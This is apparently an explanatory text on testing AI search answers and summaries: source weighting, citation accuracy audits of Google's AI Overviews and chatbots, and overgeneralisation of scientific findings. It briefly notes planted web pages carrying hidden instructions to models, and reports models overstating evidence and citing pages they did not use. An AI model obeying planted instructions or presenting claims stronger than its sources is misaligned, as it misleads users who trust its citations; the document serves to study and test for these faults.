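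A tester can detect the failure by asking about the same thing in different ways. "Benefits of the sleep supplement", "risks of the sleep supplement" and "does the sleep supplement work?" can reasonably produce answers with different emphasis, but the conclusion about whether it works should be the same.

Queries that assume a conspiracy are an extreme case. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) collected Google results on chemtrails and 15-minute cities for a week in January 2026. Believers in chemtrails think aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to alter the weather or climate. The 15-minute city is a planning idea that some people believe is a plot to monitor and control residents. The researchers compared neutral queries with loaded ones such as "15 minute city segregation".

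The loaded queries produced noticeably different overviews. Most of these rejected the conspiracy theories, but often with little more than the word "misinformation", which gives a doubtful reader no reason to change their mind. One overview cited a source that linked to a prominent conspiracy theorist's book on Amazon. The ordinary results also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. Google told The Conversation, which covered the study, that overviews are meant to match web content to the words in a query. This works badly when those words contain a false assumption, though it is reasonable for a recipe search.

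The language of the query can also narrow the evidence. Someone who asks about the supplement in English may never see a trial report published only in Japanese, even if it is the largest trial. Aral and colleagues sent only English queries, even from countries where most people would search in another language, so their results may not reflect what people there usually see. A tester can ask the question in two languages and compare the cited pages and the conclusions. French pages are the natural sources for a question about French tenancy law, whatever language the question is in. But if the English and Japanese answers differ on whether a supplement works, the system has probably missed evidence in at least one of them.

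### Weighing the pages

After retrieval, the language model must select which pages to rely on. An early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), suggested that models put too much weight on how closely a page matched the question. The researchers collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one passage for each answer and recorded which passage its reply agreed with. A passage's win rate was the share of these comparisons in which the reply agreed with it.

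They then edited the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. The win rate rose substantially when they added a line at the top saying that the text was about the question, although the line added no evidence.

Wan and colleagues tested models including LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. GPT-4 did not show the strong link between win rate and similarity to the question. The study also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models could not take a page's publisher or age into account.

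Schuster and colleagues later tested what happens when the model does know the source. They asked each question about the conflicting tables twice, first without sources and then with each table attributed to a government body, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user. They measured the effect as

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives the answer in table A. If it rises from 0.50 to 0.70 when A comes from a government body and B from a social media user, the preference is 0.20 in favour of the government body. Because the people and places were invented, the models could not fall back on what they had learned in training.

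Overall, the models ranked government bodies first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users last. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This order is often sensible, but popularity is weak evidence of accuracy, and a government body can be wrong or have an interest in the answer. Based on the two studies, a model should receive the publisher, date and funding of each page along with its text.

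### Planted and copied pages

Repetition can reverse these preferences. Schuster and colleagues found that models could switch to the less credible source's answer if it appeared more than once, and they warn that this leaves models open to disinformation. Someone who wants to sway AI answers can publish a claim on many sites and word each page to match the questions people are likely to ask. A planted page may also contain hidden instructions to the model. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) raise the related concern that search systems may be unable to avoid citing AI-written pages, which are cheap to produce in large numbers.

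Counting repeated reports as independent evidence can badly mislead a reader. The report of the sleep trial had a likelihood ratio of 2, which should raise the reader's probability from 0.30 to 0.46. Five pages that repeat the report add no further evidence, so the probability should stay at 0.46. A system that mistakes them for five independent trials would multiply the ratios to get 2⁵ = 32, which would raise the probability to 0.93.

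A system should therefore trace pages to their origin before counting them. Shared phrases, identical figures and close publication dates suggest copying. Schuster and colleagues also retrained models to ignore repetition, which reduced the bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences. To check for the problem, a builder can add one false page to a test collection, then add five copies of it and see whether the answer changes.

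Rules about the mix of sources help less with copying. Aral and colleagues propose diversity quotas for reliable sources, but five reliable sites can all carry the same press release. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, suggests ranking cited sources by authority. That would move anonymous planted pages down the list, but it might also move a newspaper's copy of the press release up.

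### What to say when sources conflict

Pages can disagree for several reasons, and each reason needs a different kind of answer. The first two examples below come from Wan and colleagues, and the others continue the invented sleep trial example.

| Reason for the conflict | Example | A fair report |
|---|---|---|
| The question covers two things | Coral snakes live in Africa according to one page and in the southern United States according to another; the name covers Old World and New World species | Answer for each group, or ask which one the reader means |
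| One fact is outdated | One page describes a collapse in Florida panther numbers; a later one describes a recovery | Lead with the later information, give its date, and mention the earlier decline as history |
| The evidence differs | One trial of the supplement finds 14 extra minutes of sleep; another finds 2 | Give both results, the size and quality of each trial, and any likely reason for the difference |
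| Values differ | Two doctors accept the same result but disagree about whether the gain is worth the cost | State the agreed result, then say who holds each view and why |

To identify outdated facts, the system needs the date of the count itself, because a page updated yesterday may contain a count from ten years ago. Newer evidence also does not always replace older evidence. For example, a new blog post should not displace a careful review from last year.

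Studies that seem to conflict are sometimes compatible. Suppose the second sleep trial is the same size as the first and has a 95% interval from −10 to 14 minutes. Chance could easily produce the 12-minute difference between the two results in trials this small. If the trials are similar enough to combine, the average gain is 8 minutes, with an interval from about −0.5 to 16.5. It is more useful to report that two small trials together suggest about 8 extra minutes, though there may be no gain at all, than to report that studies disagree.

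Disputes over values often contain factual claims, which the system needs to separate from the values. In the debate over 15-minute cities, people can reasonably disagree about how much traffic control or camera surveillance a city should have. But whether the whole idea is a secret plot to control residents is a factual question, and the claim that it is one is false. To answer fairly, the system should say so, explain why, and then describe the real disagreement.

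Builders can't rely on a model to sound less sure when its sources conflict. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), conflicting evidence tended to lower models' confidence, but the effect was not statistically significant. According to Wan and colleagues, the main alternatives to picking a side are declining to answer, giving several views or asking the reader what they mean. Asking works well in the coral snake example but would not help with the two sleep trials, because the reader has no information that would settle the disagreement.

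### False balance and false consensus

False balance means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals. Kasianenko and colleagues found that 12.5% of the overviews they analysed on 15-minute cities treated false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. They found that overviews on chemtrails, an older conspiracy theory for which Google had already demoted problematic results, rarely mentioned the theory. Newer theories may be riskier because there are fewer reliable pages rebutting them.

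False consensus is the opposite error, in which an answer hides a real disagreement. Aral and colleagues provide indirect evidence of it. They compared how much the sentences in an overview differed in meaning with how much the snippets on a page of ordinary results did, and found that the overviews were less varied on every subject. But sentences from a single answer are naturally more alike than extracts from ten separate pages, so the finding does not show how often overviews hide disagreement.

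Both errors change how far a reader's belief moves. Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 0.30, and the evidence for it has a likelihood ratio of 20. The reader should rise to about 0.90, but an answer that describes opinion as evenly divided may leave them at 0.30. If the evidence on each side cancels out instead, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 0.30, but an answer that begins "Studies show" may take them to 0.90.

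When sources disagree, the answer should say how strong the evidence is for each position and who holds it. For example, "Most trials found no effect, and the one that did was small and paid for by the maker" describes a disagreement without suggesting that the evidence is evenly split. The number of pages on each side is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because pages often copy one another. A rule to always mention both sides would create more false balance, and a rule to always give a single answer would hide real disagreements.

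A builder can test for both errors by constructing sets of sources. One set might contain nine sound studies and one weak study that contradicts them, and another might contain five studies on each side, all of similar quality. If the system writes "experts disagree" for both sets, it is prone to false balance. If it writes "studies show" for both, it is prone to false consensus.

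## Checking each claim against its source

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an AI overview's sources was largely unrelated to whether its claims matched those sources, so a builder who has vetted the sources still has to check the claims against them. The procedure is to split the answer into claims, make each claim understandable on its own, find the passage that should support it, label how the two relate, and count the labels. The choices at each step affect the final rate. The audit of Google's AI Overviews, which covered 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews, is detailed enough to show how.

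### Splitting the answer into claims

A sentence can be partly right. "The eight-week trial, which the maker paid for, found that the supplement reduced daytime fatigue" contains two claims that match the invented sleep report and one that contradicts it. Splitting the sentence into separate claims lets a checker identify the wrong one instead of having to pass or fail the whole sentence.

Each claim then has to make sense on its own, so "It lasted eight weeks" becomes "The sleep trial lasted eight weeks". Xu and colleagues used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, for this rewriting, with written rules against adding or removing information. If an overview mentions a vote "next month" without naming the month, the model must not supply one. If an overview reports that John Smith said a law would take effect in July 2026, the claim must still attribute this to him, because he may be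 wrong. By the same rule, a rewrite of "The authors write that the supplement may improve sleep" must keep both the attribution to the authors and the word "may".

In the audit's worked example, the model turned an overview of the 2026 NFL draft, where American football teams pick new players, into 13 claims. Most are fine, such as "The 2026 NFL Draft will be broadcast on ABC". But the overview names four television channels, and the claims omit one of them, ESPN. Another claim places the later rounds "over the next two days", which is unclear without the claim before it.

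Two annotators then went through the claims from 100 randomly chosen overviews. Of 1,379 claims, they judged 24 to be badly formed, half of them because the claim could not stand alone. None of the 24 added anything that was missing from the overview. The annotators also found 273 facts that the model had skipped. This gives two scores for the extraction step:

precision = sound claims ÷ all extracted claims = 1,355 ÷ 1,379 = 98.3%

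recall = sound claims ÷ (sound claims + skipped facts) = 1,355 ÷ 1,628 = 83.2%

So roughly one fact in six was never checked, and 62 of the 100 overviews had at least one such fact. This would bias the results if the skipped facts were less reliable than the rest. They may be, since a model could easily skip the most complicated sentences, where mistakes seem more likely.

The rules also required the model to leave out opinions, advice and recommendations, which are hard to call true or false. Leaving them out matters little for a question about a football draft, but someone who asks a health question may act on advice such as "Take it an hour before bed". A builder can make that advice checkable by rewriting it as "The cited page recommends taking the supplement an hour before bed".

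Splitting an answer into claims can also lose the connection between them. "The trial lasted eight weeks, so long-term use is safe" becomes a claim about the trial's length and a claim about safety, which leaves out the bad inference. When an answer uses a fact to support a conclusion, the checker should list the inference as a separate claim.

### Finding the passage and labelling the claim

Some of Google's links contain a short extract from the page, which shows roughly which passage Google meant to cite. Xu and colleagues gave the checking model these extracts and the full text of every page the overview cited. The full text matters because the sentence after an extract may qualify or withdraw it.

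For each claim, the model had to return a label, the relevant pages, the words it based the label on and a brief reason. A person can review this record quickly, but would have to redo the work to review a label alone. The five labels are below, with examples from the sleep trial.

| Label | Meaning | Invented example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly states the claim | "The trial lasted eight weeks", and the report gives eight weeks | 84.6% |
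| Vague | A cited page supports the claim only in broader terms | "The women slept 14 minutes longer", but the cited news item has only "slightly longer" | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Cited pages conflict | "The trial had 120 participants", but a news item gives 210 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | "The trial lasted eight months" | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses the claim | "Pharmacies sell the supplement without a prescription" | 7.0% |

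Xu and colleagues treated clear and vague claims as consistent with their sources, which made 89.0%, and the others as inconsistent, which made 11.0%.

The "vague" label is generous. One example in the model's instructions pairs the claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera with a page that mentions only "several hardware upgrades". This pair is labelled vague and so counts as consistent, although the page gives no particular reason to think the camera improved. Some of the vague claims would fail if a source had to give good reason to accept a claim as worded. If all the vague claims failed, the unsupported share would rise to 15.4%.

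The ambiguous label covers a different kind of fault. One overview dated Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* to 2024, as Netflix did, while The Hollywood Reporter gave 2023. The overview may well be right, but it didn't show readers that its sources disagreed.

A checker can also miss errors where a summary attaches the right number to the wrong thing. If a summary wrongly says that the placebo group slept 14 minutes longer, a careless match would pass it because the figure appears in the report. The audit's instructions to the model therefore include a warning about swapped values.

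### How often the checker is wrong

To test the model's labels, Xu and colleagues took 100 claims, 20 with each label, and had two annotators relabel them independently. The annotators' agreement was 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After they resolved their differences, their labels matched the model's on 98 of the 100 claims, including all 60 that the model had labelled ambiguous, incorrect or omitted. The other two were a claim labelled clear and a claim labelled vague, and both labels were too lenient.

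These are good results from a small sample. Even 20 correct labels out of 20 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. Lenient errors also matter more than they seem to, because most claims pass. The true share of unsupported claims is

(share flagged × share of flags that are right) + (share passed × share of passes that are wrong)

Suppose a checker flags 11% of claims and every flag is right, but 5% of the claims it passes should also have been flagged. The true share of claims that should be flagged is then 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.05, or about 15%. If the checker's lenient errors only confused clear claims with vague ones, the share stays at 11%.

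The annotators also worked from the pages that the model had matched to each claim, so they may have missed supporting sentences on other pages.

A language model doing this check may also pass a true claim based on its training data, even though the cited page doesn't contain the claim. A builder can test for this by deleting the supporting sentence from a page and rerunning the check, which should change the label from "clear" to "omitted". Changing a date or a name in the claim should change the label from "clear" to "incorrect". It also seems wise to use a different model from the one that wrote the answer, since two copies of one model could share a misreading. In the audit, a model from xAI checked text by Google's Gemini.

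### Pages the checker could not read

The audit's software did not read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms, which often require a login or block automated visitors. A video or post may therefore have supported some of the claims labelled as omitted. Of the 9,449 claims labelled incorrect or omitted, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such page. Xu and colleagues calculate that if the unread pages supported all of these claims, the inconsistent share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

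That is more generous than necessary. If a news site contradicts a claim and a video supports it, the sources conflict, so the claim moves from incorrect to ambiguous, which still counts as inconsistent. Only the omitted claims could become consistent. About 61.8% of those came from overviews with unread pages, and counting all of these as consistent would leave an inconsistent share of about 6.7%.

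Pages that changed after Google used them distorted the results more obviously. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category were consistent, compared with 94.8% in health. Many of the climate queries were about the weather, and the software often saved the cited pages hours or days after Google had written the overview, by which time the temperatures had changed. Notices about school closures caused the same problem in the jobs and education category. When Xu and colleagues removed these notices, the category's score rose from 76.9% to 87.7%. A builder testing their own system can avoid this problem by saving each page as the model received it.

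Paywalls had less effect. They affected fewer than 1% of pages, and the software kept the visible text from those pages. Xu and colleagues also excluded 92 overviews, 80 because they contained no checkable claims and 12 because they cited only social media.

Google's real error rate may be higher than 9.6%, the share of claims that were incorrect or omitted. Xu and colleagues describe this figure as an upper limit because the pages were live. Unread and outdated pages do inflate it, but lenient labels lower it, and the skipped facts could raise or lower it.

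### Citation precision and citation recall

The audit compared each claim with all the pages that an overview cited. Most readers who check anything will probably open the link beside the sentence, and this calls for two other measures:

citation recall = claims that their own links fully support ÷ all claims that need support

citation precision = links that support the claim they follow ÷ all links

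These are separate from the precision and recall of claim extraction. Suppose an answer about the sleep trial makes four claims and attaches five links.

| Claim | Links beside it | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The women slept 14 minutes longer | Trial report; maker's home page | The report does; the home page never mentions the trial |
| Daytime fatigue did not differ | News item | No, it leaves fatigue out |
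| The maker paid for the trial | None | No link to check |
| The trial lasted eight weeks | Trial report; news item | Both do |

Two of the four claims have full support from their own links, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five links support the claim beside them, so citation precision is 60%. The audit's method would score the same answer at 100%, because the trial report contains all four facts and the answer cites it somewhere. The audit's 89% therefore doesn't measure citation recall, which would probably be lower.

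A developer can raise either score at the expense of the other. An answer with ten claims and a single good link has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. Citing all eight source pages after every sentence raises recall but lowers precision, and the reader has to search eight pages for one fact. When two links support a claim together but neither does alone, a reasonable rule is to credit both.

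### Correct links that the model did not use

A linked page can fully support a sentence even if the model didn't use that page to write it. The model may have learned the fact in training or taken it from another page, then linked to a page that happened to support it. Citation precision and recall cannot detect this because they only compare the finished sentence with the linked page.

A reader who wants to confirm one fact loses nothing if the model wrote from memory instead of from the cited source. But a reader who opens three links and finds the right figure each time will reasonably conclude that the system writes from its sources, and will trust the next sentence without checking it. If the model was writing from memory, the three matches are weaker evidence about that sentence than they appear.

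Corrections are a further problem for systems that rely on their training instead of writing from the page they cite. If the journal corrects the result of the sleep trial from 14 minutes to 4, such a system will go on giving 14, beside a link to a page that now gives 4. A system that writes from the page will give the corrected figure.

A developer can test whether an answer relies on a source by changing the source. In a private copy of the pages, they change 14 minutes of extra sleep to 17 and ask the question again. If the answer still gives 14, the figure came from somewhere else. Removing the figure from every page can then show whether it came from another page or from the model's training. The altered number should be plausible, because a model might rightly disregard a figure like nine extra hours of sleep. Outside auditors generally can't edit the pages that Google retrieves, so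 this test is mostly for developers.

### From faulty claims to faulty answers

An error rate of 11% may sound tolerable, but an overview in the audit contained about 13 claims on average. If each claim had an 11% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the chance of at least one fault in an overview would be

1 − 0.89¹³ ≈ 0.78

The share Xu and colleagues observed was lower. Of the 7,491 overviews, 3,141 (41.9%) had no inconsistent claims, and the other 58.1% had at least one.

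Unsupported claims cluster, so the error rate per claim does not show how many answers contain one. If ten answers make 13 claims each and 14 of those claims are unsupported, all ten answers could contain an unsupported claim, or all 14 could fall in two answers and leave the other eight clean. The error rate per claim is 11% either way. In the audit, 4,350 overviews contained 10,816 inconsistent claims, an average of about 2.5 each. If the errors had been independent, the average faulty overview would have contained about 1.8. In 205 overviews, fewer than half the claims were consistent, and in 64 none were.

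Faults would probably cluster if a model misread a page and then built several sentences on it, or if the retrieved pages were about something else. Differences in length also lower the share of overviews with a fault. If faults were independent, a two-claim overview would have a 21% chance of containing one and a 24-claim overview a 94% chance. An even mix of the two would average 57%, well below 78%, without any clustering. The real overviews ranged from 0 to 64 claims, though the median of 12 suggests that most were less extreme in length than those in this example.

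Claims from the same answer tend to succeed or fail together, which affects how large a test needs to be: 1,300 claims from 100 answers provide less information than 1,300 claims from 1,300 answers. The claims from 100 answers are worth about 500 independent claims, according to a rough fit to the audit's figures that treats every overview as 13 claims long. A tester calculating a margin of error should therefore resample whole answers instead of single claims.

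Neither rate measures how serious a fault is. An overview has one unsupported claim whether it names a Coachella ticket seller that its cited pages never mention or gives ten times the right dose of a medicine.

### Accurate answers with weak links

The AI start-up Oumi measured accuracy and support separately. The Indian Express reports that Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches for the New York Times, using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions with checkable answers. Oumi ran them in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the hardest questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

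Accuracy rose between the two runs, but support from the linked pages fell. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the linked pages did not fully back up 37% of the accurate answers in the earlier run and 56% in the later one. Combined with the accuracy rate for each run, these figures mean that the share of all answers that were both accurate and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

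A better model might produce this pattern by answering more questions from its training and adding links afterwards. Or it might write longer answers, with more details that the links don't cover. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but a developer could by changing the pages and asking again.

Google rejected the study. Its spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA itself contains incorrect information. Infostart's *Magabiztos tévedések* (2026) adds that Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, a smaller and more carefully checked set, and says the study's questions don't reflect what people really search for.

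The complaint about wrong information in the test affects the 91%, since a faulty answer key can cause a right answer to be marked wrong or a wrong one right. It affects the 56% much less, because whether a page supports an answer doesn't depend on the key. The complaint about unrepresentative questions applies to both figures. Oumi also checked the answers with its own AI system, which can make mistakes.

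The same objection applies more strongly to a figure that spread with the story, the Indian Express's report that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour. A 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour, but only if every search produced an overview and real searches were as hard as the test. If 13.7% of searches produced an overview, as in the audit by Xu and colleagues, the figure would be about 7 million. At the 48% that one tracking firm reported, it would be about 25 million.

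### News answers judged by journalists

In a study by the BBC and the EBU, the association of public broadcasters, journalists at 22 broadcasters put 30 shared news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They rated 2,709 answers as a whole, not claim by claim, for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context.

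The EBU reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, rising to 81% when lesser issues are included. Sourcing was the most common significant issue, affecting 31% of all answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Sourcing issues covered claims that the cited page doesn't support, answers with no sources, and wrong or uncheckable statements about where information came from. A companion BBC/EBU toolkit lists others, such as invented links.

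Gemini accounts for much of the combined rate of significant sourcing issues. It had such an issue in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the combined rate would be about 18%.

Journalists can catch errors that a claim checker might miss, as one of Gemini's answers shows. Asked in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a Radio France segment without indicating that it was satire, and altered the quotation. The link went to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Gemini also relied on a Wikipedia page, which attributed the point to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled Le Monde article. A claim checker would have flagged the link. If the link had been right, the checker might have passed the satire, because the words were on the page.

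The journalists were judging how chatbots handled work by the journalists' own employers. They knew the material well, but broadcasters have a commercial interest in the result. The questions began with a request to use the relevant broadcaster's sources where possible, which may have led some chatbots to name a broadcaster whose material they had not used.

The models tested are also out of date by now, and they were already improving. The share of the BBC's own answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the October 2025 figures were still in use in July 2026.

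*Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish replication, presented in January 2026, with similar results. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers ten weeks in which the charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. For the first report, its staff scored repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current. Checking claims against cited pages would miss this error if the pages were equally outdated.

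### Why the rates differ

The headline figures range from 11% to 56%, but they measure different things.

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi | EBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | AI Overviews, February 2026 | Four chatbots, May–June 2025 |
| Questions | Trending searches | SimpleQA | 30 news questions |
| What was counted | Claims | Accurate answers | All answers |
| Checker | Language model | AI system | Journalists |
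| Fault | Cited pages contradict the claim, conflict over it or don't address it | Linked pages don't fully support the answer | Significant issue on any of five criteria |
| Rate | 11.0% | 56% | 45%, including 31% with sourcing issues |

Most of the gap between the two studies of Google comes from the unit each one counted. Oumi marked a whole answer as failing if its links left any part unsupported. If the audit's results are counted in roughly the same way, 58.1% of overviews fail, close to Oumi's 56%. Some of that agreement is probably luck, because the studies used different questions and checkers, and Oumi's figure excludes inaccurate answers.

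The EBU's 31% is also a share of answers, but it is lower than either of these figures. The EBU's journalists recorded a significant sourcing issue only when they thought the problem was serious, so one unsupported detail might not have qualified. An automated checker treats that detail like any other claim.

The choice of questions can change the rate of issues found as much as the choice of system. Excluding sourcing issues, the EBU found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which was still changing, and in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A developer could improve a published score considerably by testing on more questions like the World Cup one, so a score is hard to interpret without the list of questions.

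## Keeping the scope and the certainty of the source

A claim can pass a support check and still be stronger than its source. It may cover more people, conditions or times than the evidence does, or it may sound more certain. A system can make either error without the other, as these summaries of the invented trial show.

| Summary | Scope | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| "The supplement improves sleep" | Too broad | Too high |
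| "The supplement may improve sleep" | Too broad | Kept |
| "Eight weeks of the supplement improves sleep in women aged 65 to 80 with mild insomnia" | Kept | Too high |
| "Eight weeks of the supplement may improve sleep in women aged 65 to 80 with mild insomnia" | Kept | Kept |

The second version repeats the authors' own conclusion. It is still broader than their trial, which included no men and nobody under 65.

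### Three kinds of overgeneralisation

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested how often models broaden the findings they summarise. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them summaries of abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 of full medical articles. Two coders then looked for three kinds of conclusion in the originals and the summaries:

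- **Generic statements**, which describe a whole category without saying how many of its members they cover, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- **Present-tense results**, such as "the treatment reduces anxiety" where the original reported that it reduced anxiety in the people studied
- **Advice to act**, such as a recommendation to prescribe a therapy when the original only described its results

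A summary overgeneralised if it contained a conclusion of one of these kinds and the original didn't. In one case, an abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two stated doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A doctor who read only the summary would not know the doses, what the drug was compared with or how long the trial lasted.

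Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table gives the increase above that 20%, in percentage points, for four of the models.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

The headline range of 26 to 73% comes from the first three models. These are net figures. With the simple request, for example, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the abstracts and narrowed three, for a net of 45.

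Most models did worse when the prompt told them not to introduce any inaccuracies. Across the study, this instruction raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested the idea. The instruction also doesn't mention scope, and "the treatment reduces anxiety" is not an inaccuracy in the everyday sense. That could explain why the prompt failed to help, but not why it made generalised conclusions more likely.

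For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those by medical experts in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. This does not mean such conclusions were 4.85 times as common. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained one, the odds would be 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08, which corresponds to 68% of summaries, or a little over twice as many. The paper's abstract describes the result as "nearly five times more likely", so a summariser that copied the phrase faithfully would repeat an exaggeration.

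The comparison is also demanding, because experts wrote the digest for other experts. University press offices, which have more reason to promote their research, might have done worse.

### How people read a general statement

A generic statement such as "children like sweets" could mean that some, most or all children do, so it misleads only if readers take it more broadly than the evidence allows. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate degrees and two chatbots rated 18 research conclusions. Each conclusion appeared in a generic version ("statins reduce the risk"), a past-tense version and a hedged version. One of the five-point rating scales ran from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

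Psychologists rated the generic versions 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points narrower. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points broader than the laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 points broader. A scientist may therefore write a generic statement and expect colleagues to allow for its limits, but a lay reader will probably interpret it more broadly if a chatbot repeats it unchanged.

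The study also compared which wording people and chatbots chose as the best way to report a statistically significant effect of medium size. Of the people, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the second version in 52% of its runs, often on the grounds that it was clear and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched the people's. A chatbot's survey answers indicate which wording it tends to favour, though they don't show that it believes anything.

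Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to summarise results in the past tense. This may not help lay readers much. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, showed 101 adults real health headlines and asked what share of the group in each headline would benefit. The average answer was 54.2% when the headline used "helps", 55.0% when it used "helped", and 50.0% when it used "helps some". In the study by Peters and colleagues, the past tense narrowed people's readings overall, but it lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's.

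"Some" isn't a reliable fix either. It had only a small effect on readers, and it may misdescribe the result, because an average gain of 14 minutes in the sleep trial does not show how many of the women slept longer. It is safer to state who took part, for how long, and the average difference.

### What a summary is for

Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as overgeneralised even if its broader claim was a reasonable inference. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the discussion sections of scientific papers routinely go further than the abstracts, and that people expect a summary to include some interpretation. In his view, the study measured how closely models kept to the wording of cautious texts, and it cannot show which departures from that wording are exaggerations.

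Some of the cases the study flagged support him. One abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote that the paper concluded such surgery "is associated" with a lower incidence in the same group. That change seems unlikely to mislead anyone. The dulaglutide summary is much harder to defend, because a doctor needs the details it dropped. A builder who adopts the three categories should therefore also record what each broadening would change for the reader.

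Grawitch is right that purpose matters, but a system can interpret a finding without hiding its limits. If someone asks what the sleep trial found, the answer should cover only the women in the trial. If they ask whether the supplement might help their father, the system can report the finding and add that the trial included no men, so any benefit to him is a guess. Peters and Chin-Yee apply their standard only when a user asks for just a summary, so they disagree with Grawitch less than it first appears.

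Abstracts also overgeneralise, so using the abstract as the baseline can be too lenient. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of research that evaluates AI systems, estimates that 52.5% of abstracts go from a finding about a particular model to a claim about AI in general. A study of one small model without web access can then turn into a news story that AI fails at diagnosis. *RIGOURATE* (2026) proposes a way to detect overstatement in the paper itself. The method retrieves the paper's evidence for each claim in the abstract and introduction, then scores how far the claim's wording exceeds that evidence. A summariser that has the whole paper should take the scope from the methods and results instead of the abstract.

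### Research reports by 2026 systems

Grawitch tried Peters and Chin-Yee's three prompts on their own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same faults did not reliably appear. He calls this an anecdote because he tested only one article. A larger test of recent systems suggests the problem persists, at least when a system draws conclusions from many sources.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. They call a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. For example, one report concluded that one method of generating images looked more promising than its rival. In a paper the report cited, that method did better when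 people judged the images but worse on an automated test.

An ordinary support check would stop after finding the first result. The method of Singha Roy and colleagues searches the cited documents twice for each conclusion, once for supporting evidence and once for anything that limits or contradicts it. It groups the evidence by subject so that a result about speed is not compared with a result about quality. An automated judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The table shows the results for ResearcherBench, the largest of the four question sets.

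| System | Claims scoring 3 or more (materially smoothed) | Claims scoring 4 or 5 (severely smoothed) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

A builder shouldn't choose a model from the older rankings. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude because its summaries stayed closest to the originals, but in this test the two Claude models smoothed claims about twice as often as the two GPT models. The two studies used different tasks and model versions.

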